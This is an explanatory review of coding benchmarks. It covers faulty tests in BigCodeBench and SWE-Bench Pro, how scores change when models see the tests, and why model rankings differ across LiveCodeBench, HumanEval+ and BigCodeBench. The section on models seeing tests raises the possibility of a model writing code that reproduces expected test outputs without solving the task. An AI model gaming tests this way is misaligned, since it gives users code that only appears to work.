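The last step of the audit has the same weakness as the original benchmark. It confirms that the reference solution passes the new tests, but it doesn't check whether other correct programs pass or wrong ones fail. In task 939, the old test requires three identical names and the new test requires three different ones, so no program can return a list that satisfies both. Either the reference solution failed the original test, or the researchers changed the solution as well.

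The specific examples are much more reliable than the 57% figure, because readers can check them against the task. They show that the faults exist and how they arise. To estimate the share of faulty tasks, programmers would have to review a random sample without seeing the models' judgments.

The audit also does not show how much the faults affect scores, since it gives no results for models on the revised tasks. Weak tests raise scores, while ambiguous descriptions and faulty tests lower them. Wrongly rejected programs matter more as models improve, so a strong model's BigCodeBench score could stop rising well below 100%.

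### What happens when models can see the tests

If many failures come from details that only the tests reveal, showing models the tests should raise their scores considerably. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tried this on BigCodeBench-Hard with five fairly small models. They included all the tests in some prompts and about half in others, and used each kind of prompt with and without an instruction not to use the tests.

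The table shows the range across the five models. The results with all the tests include results from prompts that told the models not to use the tests.

| | Task description only | Description and all tests |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 15.5% to 24.4% | 37.2% to 54.7% |
| pass@5 | 29.1% to 37.2% | 57.4% to 72.3% |

The lowest pass@1 with the tests was well above the highest pass@1 without them and equaled the highest pass@5 without them.

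The gain could have two sources. The model may learn from the tests about requirements that the description leaves out, such as a column name or the type of an error. Or it may write code that produces the expected outputs for the test inputs without solving the general problem. Both would raise the score, but only the first would help a user who needs a working program.

Scores also rose, but by less, when the models could see only about half the tests. A program still had to pass the hidden tests to count as correct, so memorizing the visible answers usually wouldn't have been enough. This suggests that part of the gain came from a better understanding of the task, although the hidden tests may have been similar to the visible ones.

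Choi and colleagues' repair experiments support the same conclusion. They gave three models faulty programs for 127 BigCodeBench tasks, with or without the output of the failed tests. In one version, the programs were reference solutions in which people had planted mistakes. In another, they were failed attempts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

| Model | Planted mistakes, no test output | Planted mistakes, with test output | Failed attempts, no test output | Failed attempts, with test output |
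|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 67.7% | 17.3% | 50.4% |
| o4-mini | 66.1% | 70.9% | 15.0% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 76.4% | 81.1% | 13.4% | 44.9% |

Test output barely helped with the planted mistakes but roughly tripled the success rate on the failed attempts. Hidden requirements would explain this. A reference solution with a planted mistake still contains the right column names, file names and other conventions, so a model only has to find the mistake. A failed attempt may follow the description and still break a convention that the model can learn only from the tests.

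Other explanations are possible. The planted mistakes were small edits and may have been easier to find without help. Test output also helps with ordinary bugs, because it shows where a program goes wrong. The 127 tasks aren't typical either, because the researchers kept only tasks for which three models had each produced a failing program. That selection favors hard tasks, but also tasks with faulty tests.

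The failed attempts were often close to passing. On average, gpt-oss-20b's programs passed 46.5% of the tests for their task, and only 20.5% of the programs failed every test. BigCodeBench gives no credit for partial success, so a single disputed test can make an otherwise good program fail.

Jin and colleagues let a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, revise its BigCodeBench-Hard programs after errors. It received an error signal in 70% to 76% of its runs but fixed the problem in at most 2% of those cases. They attribute this to verdicts too coarse to show what needed fixing. A larger model might have done better with the same information, but the contrast with results from the full tests is large. A BigCodeBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model saw the tests, their detailed output, or only a brief verdict.

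### Faults in repository tasks

Larger and more realistic tasks have similar problems. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent changes the code of an existing software project, and tests determine whether the change works. There are usually many ways to make such a change, and the agent may choose names or error messages that differ from those in the tests.

SWE-Bench Pro V2, a revision from October 2026, repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks (66%). Elasky and colleagues revised or excluded a similar share of BigCodeBench tasks (68%). The two reviews used different standards, and a task that needed repair may still have scored most programs correctly. But a benchmark in which two thirds of the tasks needed changes can't support fine distinctions between leading models, even if its tasks resemble real work more closely than BigCodeBench's do.

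## The same models on different benchmarks

Much stronger models tend to score higher on every benchmark, but models of similar strength often rank differently across benchmarks, and a model can have a large lead on one and none on another. This suggests that programming is not a single skill, or that not every benchmark measures it well.

### LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+ in 2024

Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between models' scores on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench and their scores on HumanEval+. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.

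The models fell into two clusters. Commercial models and base models scored about the same on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, while many open models fine-tuned to follow instructions did well only on HumanEval+. DeepSeek-Instruct-1.3B, a very small model, solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but only 26.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. It beat Google's Gemini Pro on HumanEval+ but did considerably worse than it on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 4.3 points on HumanEval+ and by 16.2 points on LiveCodeBench as a whole.

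Jain and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models had overfitted to HumanEval, becoming good at its particular problems, whether through leaked copies or model selection. They also suggest that developers of open models may have used less varied training data. A model trained mostly on short functions could become good at writing new ones without getting much better at contest problems.

Difficulty alone can't explain the two clusters. If the LiveCodeBench problems were simply harder, the base models and commercial models should also have scored much lower on them. Prompts may explain part of the gap, because the base models received a worked example of the required format, while the fine-tuned models received only instructions. Small models may have lost points by getting the format wrong.

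Fine-tuning also raised LiveCodeBench scores, by 8.2 points for Llama 3 70B and 7.3 for DeepSeek's 33B model, so these models had learned more than the answers to HumanEval. New problems in the style of HumanEval could distinguish memorization from narrow but real skill, because only a model that had memorized the old problems would do noticeably worse on the new ones.

### What a correlation depends on

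The scores on LiveCodeBench's own four tasks agree much more closely. The correlation is 0.96 between code execution and test output prediction, and 0.89 between code generation and code execution. But all four tasks use problems from the same contests, so a model trained on those contests could score higher on every task. The high correlations therefore don't show that LiveCodeBench predicts performance on other kinds of programming.

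Correlations also depend on how much the models differ. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its general ability and an unrelated part specific to the benchmark. If ability varies between models with a standard deviation of A points, and the specific part with a standard deviation of S points on each benchmark, the correlation between two benchmarks is

r = A² / (A² + S²).

With A = 15 and S = 6, the correlation is 0.86. If the study includes only models of similar ability, so that A is 4, the correlation falls to 0.31, even though the benchmarks haven't changed. A high correlation across models of very different ability is therefore little help in choosing between two models of similar ability.

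ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) lists scores for a wide range of open models, from about 7 billion to 236 billion parameters. Sixteen of them have scores on HumanEval+, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to February 2025. The correlations with LiveCodeBench are:

| Benchmark | Correlation with LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Complete prompt | 0.83 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Complete prompt | 0.76 |
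| HumanEval+ | 0.62 |

With 16 models, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about 0.57 to 0.94 and the interval for the last from about 0.18 to 0.85, so the order of the three figures could be due to chance. The scores also come from more than one setup, because ByteDance used published results where it could.

Individual models' relative scores still differ a lot between benchmarks. CodeQwen1.5-7B, OpenCoder-8B and Seed-Coder-8B all score 78.7% on HumanEval+, but they score 3.0%, 17.1% and 24.7% respectively on LiveCodeBench. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores higher than DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on LiveCodeBench (30.7% to 28.9%) but lower on BigCodeBench (52.3% to 59.7%).

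### Six models on four benchmarks

Sharifloo and colleagues ran six models on 865 tasks in 2025, generating one program per task. They used HumanEval, 378 MBPP tasks, the 175 LiveCodeBench problems released from January to April 2025, and BigCodeBench-Hard with the Instruct prompt. Their failure counts give these scores:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
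| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.8% | 97.1% | 69.1% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 95.7% | 97.6% | 58.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.5% | 97.6% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 91.5% | 42.9% | 31.8% |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 82.9% | 93.9% | 37.1% | 23.0% |

The models rank almost identically on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. On BigCodeBench-Hard, however, Llama 3.3 70B moves from fifth place to first and Claude Sonnet 4 from first to fifth. Claude solved 121 LiveCodeBench problems to Llama's 75, but only 39 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks to Llama's 47.

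#### Is the reversal real?

The simplest way to check whether a lead could be due to chance is to treat the two scores on each benchmark as independent. Claude's 26.3-point lead on LiveCodeBench is then about five times its standard error of 5.1 points. Llama's 5.4-point lead on BigCodeBench-Hard has a standard error of 5.3 points, so chance could easily produce it.

But the scores aren't independent, because both models attempted the same tasks. A paired test is better because it ignores the tasks that both models solved or both failed, which say nothing about which is stronger. If a is the number of tasks that only the first model solved and b the number that only the second solved, the gap in standard errors is roughly

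z = (a − b) / √(a + b).

On BigCodeBench-Hard, a − b is 8 in Llama's favor. Sharifloo and colleagues don't report a and b separately, but they do break down each model's failures by how many models failed the same task. These figures imply that exactly one of Claude and Llama solved between 18 and 40 of the tasks, so Llama's lead is between 1.3 and 1.9 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. By the same calculation, Claude's lead on LiveCodeBench is 5.8 to 6.6 standard errors.

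Claude's large lead over Llama on LiveCodeBench doesn't carry over to BigCodeBench-Hard, where even the end of the 95% interval most favorable to Claude puts it only about 3 points ahead. However, the data don't show that Llama is better on BigCodeBench-Hard.

The ranking of all six models on BigCodeBench-Hard may be mostly chance. According to Cochran's Q test, which extends the paired comparison to several models, differences at least this large would occur about 13% of the time if all six were equally good. For LiveCodeBench, that probability is far below one in a million.

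#### The tasks that no model solved

BigCodeBench-Hard separates the models poorly partly because all six failed the same 76 tasks, more than half of the total:

| Benchmark | Solved by all six | Solved by some | Solved by none |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 113 | 50 | 1 |
| MBPP | 318 | 58 | 2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 43 | 97 | 35 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 14 | 58 | 76 |

Only the tasks in the middle column affect the ranking. BigCodeBench-Hard has 58 of them, the same number as the much easier MBPP.

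Sharifloo and colleagues read the failed programs for all 114 tasks in the last column and sorted the causes into four types. Different models can fail the same task for different reasons, so a task can count under more than one type.

| Cause of failure | LiveCodeBench (35 tasks) | BigCodeBench-Hard (76 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 31 (89%) | 35 (46%) |
| Mistaking the task for another kind of problem | 20 (57%) | 24 (32%) |
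| Wrong format | 10 (29%) | 32 (42%) |
| Mishandled special case | 1 (3%) | 27 (36%) |

Nearly all the unsolved problems on LiveCodeBench involved a faulty algorithm, while formatting and special cases mattered much more on BigCodeBench-Hard. Task 964, for example, requires a function that converts the files in a folder to CSV, and every model's program missed the files in subfolders. In task 945, the models correctly used regression to forecast sales but didn't allow for trends that change direction.

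Some failures blamed on format or special cases may really come from descriptions that leave out details the tests require.

#### Literal reading and sensible convention

To find out why Llama did so well on BigCodeBench-Hard, Sharifloo and colleagues looked at tasks that it solved and other models failed. There were eight tasks that only Llama solved and two that only Claude solved. They found that Llama often followed the task description literally, while stronger models added reasonable assumptions that the tests didn't allow for.

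Task 147 requires a program to go through a range of network addresses. The first address normally identifies the network itself, and the last one sends a message to every device on it. Programmers therefore usually skip both, and Python's `hosts()` method does so automatically, returning 254 addresses for a range of 256. Claude followed this convention and failed, while Llama included every address and passed.

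This example shows how a model can lose points for following good practice, but it doesn't prove that this is why Llama came first. The researchers looked for an explanation after seeing the ranking and concentrated on tasks where Llama had succeeded. They would also need to check how often Llama's literal reading made it fail where Claude passed. Llama's lead could also be due to chance.

#### Code complexity and failure

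On LiveCodeBench, more models failed problems whose reference solutions were longer and more complicated. Sharifloo and colleagues measured these solutions in several ways, including their length, the number of function calls and the number of decision points. Single measures explained up to 32% of the variation in how many models failed a problem. They found no significant link on the other three benchmarks.

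The difference makes sense for BigCodeBench-Hard. Its solutions average about 16 lines, compared with 30 for LiveCodeBench, but contain nearly as many function calls. A short program can still fail because of one wrong column name, and none of these measures would capture that kind of error.

The evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks, though. On BigCodeBench-Hard, length and nesting depth each explained about 14% to 15% of the variation, with p-values of 0.07 to 0.09. A link that strong would be highly significant across 148 tasks. The p-values are consistent with an analysis of only about 20 data points, which may have been too few to detect a real link.

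### More recent models

Klassert had four open models from 2025 generate ten programs for every task in LiveCodeBench version 6 and BigCodeBench. The thesis's counts of correct programs give these scores for the Instruct prompt and the more detailed "fusion" prompt.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench, Instruct | BigCodeBench, fusion | LiveCodeBench answers without a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
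| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.5% | 45.2% | 57.0% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 10% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.0% | 43.4% | 54.5% | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 43.1% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B leads Qwen3-Coder by 8.8 points on LiveCodeBench and trails it by 1.8 points on BigCodeBench. If the scores are independent, the first gap is at least four standard errors and the second may be less than one. As with Claude and Llama, a clear lead on LiveCodeBench disappears on BigCodeBench, but the reversal is uncertain. The fusion prompt raised every model's BigCodeBench score by 10 to 12 points without changing their order, so the missing details in the Instruct prompt don't explain why the two benchmarks rank these models differently.

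The LiveCodeBench scores depend heavily on a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. Nemotron often used up the limit while reasoning and produced no program in half of its answers. The programs it did produce were correct 87.5% of the time, the highest rate of the four models. That rate overstates Nemotron's ability, because it probably finished more often on easy problems, but a higher limit could well have changed the ranking. Contamination may also have affected the scores.

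Papers from 2026 still use LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench together. *Stable-DiffCoder* uses LiveCodeBench and both the full and Hard sets of BigCodeBench, and *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* includes both among its 58 benchmarks. Both papers study diffusion models, which can fill in several parts of a text at once instead of writing it from left to right.

Other studies test newer general-purpose models on only one of the two benchmarks. Jin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on BigCodeBench-Hard, and *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on LiveCodeBench. Results from such studies can't be fairly compared because the prompts, token limits and scoring software differ. The pattern in the 2025 models therefore may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

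### Do the scores predict other programming work?

A benchmark is also more useful if its scores predict performance on other tasks. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin et al., 2026) tested ten base models on several short coding benchmarks. It then compared their rankings with those of the finished models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked repository tasks.

| Benchmark for the base model | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified |
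|---|---|
| RepoBench (completing code that uses other files) | 0.83 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.76 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.46 |
| MBPP | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | −0.39 |

With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. The last three results are therefore compatible with no relation, and the negative figure for HumanEval doesn't show that better HumanEval scores lead to worse agents. The developers' later training, which differed from model to model, also affected the results. BigCodeBench wasn't part of the comparison.

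Yu and colleagues suggest that some benchmarks predicted poorly because the models' scores were too close together. MBPP scores ranged from 67% to 86%, while SWE-bench scores ranged from 39% to 81%. But RepoBench predicted best even though its scores covered an even narrower range, from 73% to 83%, so the type of task probably matters too.

Training experiments are stronger evidence, because they change one model and show which of its scores move. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) tested public models fine-tuned for SWE-bench. Four were based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which scored 7.0% on SWE-bench and 28.2% on LiveCodeBench. The fine-tuned versions scored between 34.4% and 40.2% on SWE-bench, and between 25.2% and 29.6% on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench changes could be due to chance, because each model wrote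 one program for each of 341 problems.

The researchers also tested the models on code from Django, a Python web framework that supplies 46% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. All four models got slightly better at writing a missing function, but worse at finishing a half-written one and at repairing a broken one. So training for SWE-bench didn't reliably help with other tasks, even in the same code base. Much of the gain on SWE-bench may have come from learning to work as an agent, which the other tests didn't require. Two of the seven fine-tuned models in the study also sometimes didn't follow the required output format, which lowered their scores.

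Models' rankings can reverse between benchmarks even without special training for SWE-bench. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on LiveCodeBench, 61.0% to 28.2%, but loses at completing Django functions, 43.5% to 60.2%. The Django gap is more than four standard errors, so chance in the selection of functions is unlikely to explain it. Memorization could, because the Django code dates from 2022 and both models may have seen it in training.

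On BigCodeArena, people try out programs written by two models and vote for the one they prefer. *BigCodeArena* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.43 between these votes and BigCodeBench, compared with 0.68 for coding questions on Chatbot Arena, another voting site. It attributes the weak agreement to BigCodeBench's restriction to Python. Voters may also care about things the tests don't measure, such as how a web page looks.

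### Four explanations for the differences

A difference between two benchmarks can have several causes at once. Each of the four below predicts something that researchers could check:

| Explanation | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks require different skills | The difference remains on new, correctly scored tasks of similar difficulty, and appears on other benchmarks of the same kind |
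| Contamination | The model loses its advantage on problems from after its training cutoff or on reworded problems |
| Different mixes of difficulty | The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks when the tasks are equally hard |
| Scoring faults | The difference shrinks when researchers repair the tests or change the evaluation settings |

#### Different skills

*DevBench* (2026) provides some evidence that models good at one coding skill aren't always good at another. It tests nine models in six programming languages on six kinds of task. The rank correlation between using programming interfaces correctly and understanding the purpose of code is only 0.16, while the correlation between understanding purpose and continuing a pattern is 0.74. Each figure covers all 54 combinations of model and language, so the low one may partly reflect differences between languages. *DevBench* treats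 the correlations as descriptive and doesn't claim to have identified separate abilities.

If skills explain the results for Claude and Llama, Llama should also do about as well as Claude on other benchmarks that require many libraries. The BigCodeBench-Hard ranking alone can't show that skills are the explanation, because the benchmark's tests could produce the same ranking.

#### Contamination

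Contamination could have inflated Claude's lead on LiveCodeBench. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, before any of the 175 problems appeared, while Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, after the last of them.

But memorization would have to be extensive to explain the whole lead. If Claude would have solved 42.9% of the problems without memorization, the same as Llama, it would have needed memorized solutions to 46% of the rest to reach 69.1%. The problems are very recent, so a smaller effect is much more plausible. For comparison, the estimated jump in GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench score at its training cutoff was about 9 points.

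#### Different mixes of difficulty

*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* classifies the 175 LiveCodeBench problems as 43 easy, 52 medium and 80 hard. BigCodeBench-Hard has no comparable easy group, and its many unsolved tasks lower every model's score. This could narrow one model's lead over another, as saturation does when scores are near the maximum.

Removing the tasks that all six models solved or all six failed makes the comparison fairer. Of the remaining 97 LiveCodeBench problems, Claude solved 78 and Llama 32. Of the remaining 58 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, Claude solved 25 and Llama 33. Claude still has no lead on BigCodeBench-Hard, so the large number of tasks that no model solved can't be the only reason. Running both models on all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks would show whether Claude does better on the easier ones.

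#### Scoring faults

Faulty tests could easily account for Llama's lead on BigCodeBench-Hard. If the tests wrongly rejected eight more of Claude's programs than of Llama's, the two models would really be tied. That many errors is plausible, since the audit of BigCodeBench found major problems in at least 30% of its tasks.

Scoring errors could explain the change in order much more easily than the loss of Claude's full 26-point lead. Restoring that lead would require Claude to have 86 correct programs instead of 39, which would mean the tests had wrongly rejected 47 of its programs and none of Llama's.

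Sharifloo and colleagues have published their experimental data. Reviewers could use it to find the 18 to 40 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks that only one of the two models solved, then check both models' programs against the task descriptions without knowing which model wrote each one.
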